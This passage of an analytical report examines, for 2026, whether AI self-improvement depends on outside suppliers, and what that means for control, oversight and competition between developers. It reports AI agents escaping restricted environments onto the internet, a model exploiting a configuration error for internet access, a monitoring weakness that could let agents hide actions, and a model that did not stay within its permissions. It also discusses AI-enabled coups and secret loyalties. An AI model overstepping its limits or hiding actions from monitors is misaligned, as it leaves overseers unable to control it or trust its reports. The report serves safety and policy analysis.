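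A doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic must also compare the pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant AI help. METR used a different baseline, the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate of 1.9 does not by itself show whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

The two organisations roughly agreed about the causes. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had been key to keeping progress fast since then. METR also thought other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI played the main role by October 2026. They disagreed more about how to describe the pace, and METR thought the public version of the August report understated it.

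Anthropic's determination of 10 November rests on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is compatible with the system card from the day before, which assessed a single existing model. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely if the trend continues, so by declaring the threshold met, Anthropic implied that it expects its progress to speed up again. But this expectation is for a company that will gain more staff, chips and money, not for one limited to what it already has.

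Anthropic had a practical reason to use forecasts. A benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the company has finished the research and trained the models, so AI may already be speeding up its own development more than the latest scores suggest. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

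Forecasts are harder for outsiders to judge than scores. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them from the public report.

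## What each view implies for control

If a developer's self-improvement loop depends on other organisations, those organisations can slow it by refusing to supply what it needs. If the loop is self-contained, they have far fewer ways to intervene, and any limits would have to be in force before it starts. In both cases, anyone able to intervene would also have to know what was happening inside the company and want to stop it.

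### What each supplier could withhold

The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that already has a large stock of working chips.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon research would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New and replacement chips | Months to years, because installed chips keep working |
| Cloud companies | The use of machines they own | Hours |
| Power companies | Electricity | As soon as any backup supply runs out |
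| Investors and lenders | New money | Months to years, depending on the developer's cash |
| Staff | Their work | Days while the research needs people, and later perhaps not at all |
| The company's board | Its approval, and the chief executive's job | Days |
| Governments | Permission, export licences, contracts | Days under existing law, months or years if they need a new one |

Chip makers have little immediate power over a self-contained loop, because a developer who can't buy new chips would lose only the ones that fail. If a tenth of them fail each year, the developer would still have about 93 percent of its original computing power after eight months. If its computing power had instead grown at the global rate, it would have about 220 percent, so the cutoff would seriously set back a developer whose loop needs growing compute.

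The owner of a rented data centre can act much faster than a company that has already sold its chips. Where Amazon or Google owns the machines that run Claude, it could in principle switch them off within hours, though its contract probably limits when it may do so. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, so it could move some of its work elsewhere if one supplier refused to serve it.

Investors lose much of their power once they have paid. A developer with $70 billion in cash could spend $20 billion a year more than it earns for three and a half years. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and the price later fell below that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The fall did not reduce the company's cash, although a lasting one would make it harder to raise more.

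Employees could have stopped most research in 2026, because humans supervised even the work that Claude led at Anthropic. But each task AI takes over weakens this power, and employees who leave can no longer see what the company is doing.

A supplier that could stop the loop may have good reasons not to. Chip makers earn more when developers expand, and investors who bought shares because they expected rapid progress would lose money if it ended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. The Indian Express reports that those who disagreed included Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, a leading supplier of AI chips, and President Trump, whose government has the most authority over American developers.

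### Companies that paused their own training

In 2026, developers stopped parts of their own work several times. In July, a large number of AI agents entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission. OpenAI's first pause followed and lasted two weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

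The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software faults, escaped, and reached the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

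OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided on its own when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

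OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026). Shelving a release protects customers and costs the company income, but the company can still use the model for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

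Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In November it postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security faults in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

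These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop its own loop, at least for a few weeks, but not that anyone else could make it stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The pauses of 2026 tested only whether developers were willing, because each company chose for itself what to pause and for how long, although public criticism and the prospect of regulation may well have influenced both.

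### Limits that would have to come first

The usual signs of a developer's progress are its chip orders, power contracts, job advertisements and new products. A self-contained loop might produce none of these, because the company would use the same chips and as much electricity as before, hire fewer people, and keep its best models to itself. A government that waited for visible evidence might therefore learn of the acceleration only after most of it had happened.

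Rules that apply when a company releases a model would also miss a model that works only inside the laboratory. One example is the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the government would examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Amodei's proposals for legislation, published on 30 November, would cover developers' internal work. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Regulators could block training or internal use, for example if a model's abilities passed certain limits but the safeguards had not improved to match (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει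 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to begin with 14 days and may lengthen the wait later. The wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if research and training took no time, a developer could complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90 days.

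Limiting the number of generations would not limit how much each one improves on the last. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait, so the developer might have many improvements ready when it ended. And a company could avoid the rule by continually updating one model, as OpenBrain does, unless each large update counted as a new model. The wait would still give people time to examine a system before it began to shape the next one. But the 14-day wait is voluntary, and Anthropic can shorten or abandon it.

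### Whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to notice an acceleration in time. The public version put the acceleration below the factor of 2 that the company's policy treats as a warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

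METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

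The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any such estimate, so these measurements could not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that it had. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public report. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its amended prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

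METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, its progress in that time would have taken more than seven months at the old pace. A much faster self-improvement loop could produce several generations of models before an equally careful review appeared.

Outside reviewers did find errors in Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the evidence in the section on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion, and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk from the models concerned was very low. Anthropic has also held considerable power over what reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and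 Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the review altogether, though it removed nothing from it. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

Crossing the threshold gives no outsider the power to halt research. The measures Zinner describes in Anthropic's policy include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and more ambitious work on security and alignment. Anthropic also recommends stricter steps for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to taking alone. In its prospectus, the company warns that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as AI takes over more of the work. If that happened, even its managers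 and board might not know when to intervene.

### The White House accord

The main American agreement on frontier AI leaves decisions with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
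- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- outside auditors who assess whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it applies to a loop that runs entirely inside a company. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) records. Until the government can assess advanced systems itself, it has to rely on the companies' assurances, according to a report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. An independent board committee could also help, because a board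 can act within days and has authority over the chief executive.

The government can also compel AI companies to disclose information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of them, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Both steps would give officials information that the companies have withheld from the public, but no way to stop a training run. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, which could give officials that power.

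### Control by a small group

Even if outsiders can stop the loop, the public may have no say in it. If a developer needs chips from one manufacturer and permission from one president, its loop depends on other organisations, but three people could still decide its future in a private meeting.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the danger of such an arrangement in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems able to do this work could remove the need for their cooperation.

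*AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways this might happen. A head of state or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into computers before anyone else had comparable help.

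Automated research makes all of these easier. Fewer employees would know what the company was training, so fewer could object or warn others. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helped build. Rapid progress could also widen the gap between the laboratory's internal systems and those available to everyone else. Security measures can have a similar side effect. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which makes theft harder but may also mean that fewer people can see how the company uses them.

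The argument describes an untested possibility. A company with excellent AI researchers would still not control an army, and putting AI into weapons or government offices takes time and usually many people's approval. If several developers advanced together, none would have a large advantage. The danger is therefore greatest if a self-contained loop gives one developer a long lead in a short time, because no other organisation would need to cooperate. But a dependent loop could lead to the same result if the few suppliers it needed joined the plot.

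### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without a coup or any sudden leap in AI capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, leaving, or refusing to pay or fight, as well as by voting.

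If AI can do the work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to rely on people less. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. These effects can reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on influencing the laws that govern it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

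This argument is a particular problem for anyone reassured by the loop's dependence on organisations. Firms, markets and governments might still supply chips, money and permission, and any of them could still withhold these. But if AI systems did most of the work in those institutions too, the institutions would no longer depend on the public, and a decision to withhold might no longer reflect what people wanted.

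However, institutions also look after people for reasons other than economic need. Many states support retired and disabled citizens whose labour they don't need, and the law protects the property of people who produce nothing. Voters could insist on keeping such protections while they still have the power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough, because those protections developed in societies that needed most of their citizens, and no society has yet had to maintain them without that need.

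### AI that could maintain itself

A self-contained loop still needs electricity, spare parts and repairs from outside, so it would soon fail if every person stopped cooperating. Cotra has also written about self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep going without people. Its machines would have to run power stations, mine materials, manufacture chips and repair one another.

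AI could improve itself without being self-sufficient, and vice versa. A developer might automate its software research within a few years, long before robots could operate a complete chip industry. A self-sufficient population of AI systems might keep running for decades without becoming more capable.

If the self-contained loop comes first, there will be a period in which AI can improve itself quickly but people can still cut off its power. The period could be long because the chip industry needs many specialised factories, though very capable AI might shorten it by designing better robots or simpler ways to make chips. Until the machines could supply themselves, power companies, data centre owners and governments could all stop the loop, even if it needed no additional chips or researchers.

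Developers may also reduce their dependence on other organisations for ordinary reasons. Anthropic is using Claude to help replace other companies' software with its own, because outside code can contain security faults. The change is tiny compared with running a chip factory and may well make the company safer, but it also makes Anthropic slightly less dependent on others.

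## What each view implies for competition

If recursive self-improvement is self-contained, each improvement stays inside the company that made it and speeds up the next, so the first developer to start should pull further ahead. If it depends on other organisations, rivals can buy from the same suppliers, hire the same people and study the products on sale, so capability tends to spread and leads stay short.

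### When a single winner is likely

Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, asks when one project would end up far ahead of all the others. The project's AI would have to improve itself faster on its own than it could by trading with the rest of the economy. Otherwise a project that trades would overtake one that works alone, and AI progress would stay tied to progress in the wider economy.

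Whether one AI project gains a large lead depends heavily on whether developers keep their algorithms secret. If they share them or license them for a fee, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system whenever it is profitable, and a single winner is unlikely. If the leading projects keep their algorithms secret, the top one could gain a substantial advantage over its nearest rival. Outsiders might not notice early on, because such a project may buy very little.

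Hoffman builds a small model of the choice between the two routes. An AI has software (S), which only it can improve, and hardware (H), which it can only buy. Its intelligence depends on

S^α × H^β

where α and β are the elasticities of intelligence with respect to software and hardware. The AI divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. The share of effort that it should devote to software is α / (α + β), whatever the price of hardware. If the two inputs matter equally, it should spend half its effort working for customers.

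With intelligence equal to S^α × H^β, growth accelerates without limit if the exponents of the inputs that can grow add up to more than one. Some invented values show what this means for competition:

- With α = 0.6 and β = 0.6, an AI that works alone on fixed hardware slows down, because 0.6 is below one. An AI that also trades for hardware has a total of 1.2 and accelerates, so the loner falls behind.
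- With α = 1.2 and β = 0.1, the AI accelerates either way. It should spend about 92 percent of its effort on its own software, and it has little need of anyone else.

In the model, nobody can buy or copy software. In the real industry, rivals can do some of both, and the chance of a single winner depends on how much they can buy or copy.

### A steady lag and a growing gap

Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month, and one is four months ahead. The leader then automates much of its research and doubles its pace. The table compares a follower that never does the same with one that doubles its pace when it reaches the capability at which the leader did.

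| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower that never speeds up | Gap | Follower that speeds up later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

If only the leader speeds up, the gap is 16 units after a year and still growing. If the follower speeds up too, the gap settles at 8 units, which is twice the original gap but still four months of progress at the faster pace. If the leader's pace kept rising, the gap would keep widening even though the follower stayed four months behind.

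The gap in capability determines what the leader can do that nobody else can match or defend against, and the lag determines how long it has before others catch up.

### How fast capability spreads

The best public evidence on how quickly AI capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the best open model trailed by four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average lag had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

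The test was lenient because it counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Later tests of narrower skills mostly found longer lags. The table draws on Epoch AI's results, listed in *Open-weight models*, and on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

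| Skill | Date of the result | Lag of open models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Working out furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so by its tests the lag had shortened. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, still found the same open model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American ones. The lag can be short while the gap in capability is still significant, as the example of the two developers shows. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index only 3.4 months after a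 closed model had reached that level, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public benchmarks.

The leader's closest rivals, however, are other American companies rather than the makers of open models. Four American companies released GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark between February and April 2026, and in Epoch AI's data these models scored within about three points of one another. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. No company had a clear lead by the spring of 2026, at least among released models.

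### Copying, hiring and distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of a leader's computing power might keep up. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The company with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the output of the leader's models.

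Other developers can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Learning that something is possible helps, because rivals can then commit people and chips to it with more confidence. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime.

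Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, but this doesn't always help the company that is behind. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, while others have left less well-equipped organisations for richer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

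Improvements also spread through shared suppliers. Some vendors sell training environments to several frontier developers, so what a vendor learns from one customer can improve what it sells to others. Anthropic trains Claude partly on chips from Google, a competitor.

Distillation is probably the most effective of these channels. A developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were enough to pass many of DeepSeek-R1's skills to other models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute without closing it. Willison reports that Anthropic called for a crackdown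 on "industrial-scale distillation operations" in the summer of 2026.

Copying and distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower needs better methods of its own or more chips to overtake the leader. If capability spreads this way, many developers would therefore be capable, but the same few would quite possibly stay in front.

### What the leaders keep to themselves

These lags all exclude models that developers have kept internal, such as the three Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. If a developer uses a model for four months before selling it, and rivals take another four to match it, the real lead is eight months. Rivals also can't distil an unreleased model, because they can't query it.

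A leader with more chips can also run more copies of its best model as researchers. Epoch AI thinks this could widen its lead in capability within a few years, even if its lead in computing power stays the same. That would be the start of what the self-contained view predicts.

Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving rivals a "roadmap", as McCandlish put it in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. This reason supports both views. He evidently believes that Anthropic has useful methods its rivals lack, which Hoffman's condition for a lone winner requires, but also that rivals could use these methods if they read about them. Such a lead lasts only until somebody leaks or rediscovers the methods, whereas a lead in chips would survive full publication. However, companies in slow-moving industries protect trade secrets too.

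### Whether the leader would still sell to customers

Selling brings in money but uses chips that could be doing research. A rough calculation shows why the two views lead to different choices.

Two hypothetical developers each have 100 units of computing power and use half for customers and half for research. The first stops selling, moves everything to research and can no longer afford to expand. The second keeps selling, maintains the even split and expands its computing power 3.3-fold a year, the global growth rate. At the start, the first developer has twice as much research compute as the second. The second catches up after about seven months, and after two years it has more than five times as much as the first.

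If better algorithms alone can sustain an acceleration, and most of that acceleration happens within the seven months, the leader gains by withdrawing from the market. If the loop needs growing compute or takes several years, the company that stayed in the market takes the lead. A developer with plenty of cash, or with chips already on order, could stay out of the market for longer than the example allows.

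Hoffman points out that a project can buy hardware with borrowed money but cannot buy its own algorithmic improvements. With enough outside money, it should put all of its AI's effort into improving its software and let investors fund the hardware. Such a developer would look self-contained to its customers, who would see no new products, but it would depend on its investors for every expansion.

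The incentive to sell was very strong in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. A leading company that chose not to sell would lose this income to its rivals.

A developer can compromise by selling an older model and keeping its best one for research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Competition limits how long it can do this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) concludes that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If open models match a product within about half a year, a developer that depends on revenue from customers has to release something better before then, and each release helps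 spread capability by giving rivals a new model to distil.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures at first and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

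The signatories accepted that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the developers might be safer if they slowed down together, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

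Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports, while Trump and Huang, who headed Nvidia until November, disagreed. Companies paused some of their own work in 2026, but none had to rely on a rival doing the same.

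Trump repeated his objection at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI). American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

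How serious that danger is depends on whether the loop is self-contained. If Chinese developers advance largely by copying and distilling American models, a slower frontier leaves them less to copy. They could catch up during an American pause, but to go much further they would need their own discoveries and far more chips. If the loop is self-contained, a Chinese developer that reached its starting point with enough chips could continue alone. A one-sided pause would then be much more dangerous for the country that paused.

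### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

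Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump met President Xi Jinping there, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

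None of these announced terms limits how fast either country may automate AI research. The chip restrictions affect the pace more, but only for one country, and they would do little to slow a self-contained loop.

### Whether a slowdown is necessary and possible to check

If the loop depends on growing inputs, a joint slowdown is less urgent, because the supply of chips, power and money already limits the pace. It is also easier to check, because governments could agree to limit chip deliveries or new data centres, which are hard to hide. But many countries and companies would have to join. With many developers only months apart, any of them could take the lead by staying out. The limits would also need regular tightening, since better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips.

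If the loop is self-contained, a joint slowdown matters most before any developer has pulled ahead. Suppliers could do little to slow the race, and each developer would fear that the first to start the loop would stay in front. Once one developer had pulled ahead, it might be able to slow down alone. In the example in which only the leader doubled its pace, the leader could stop completely after a year, and the follower would need another 16 months to catch up. The leader would decide whether to use that time for safety.

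A self-contained loop might show few outward signs, so inspectors would need to know what the existing chips were computing and how fast the internal models were improving. This raises McCandlish's worry about a roadmap, since a rival could learn how to speed up its own work from the evidence that proves a developer has slowed down. Evaluators who work inside the company and keep its methods confidential, as Amodei proposes, would reduce this problem. If the developers were in rival countries, each government would have to trust the evaluators in the other's laboratories.

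Inspections would also have to be frequent. If inspectors visit every three months, a developer that secretly gains one unit a month is 3 units ahead of the agreement at the first visit. If its pace doubles every month, it is 7 units ahead by then (1 + 2 + 4) and gains another 56 (8 + 16 + 32) before the second visit. The testing methods that Bessent hoped to exchange with China are for models that a developer is about to release, so they could miss this kind of cheating entirely.
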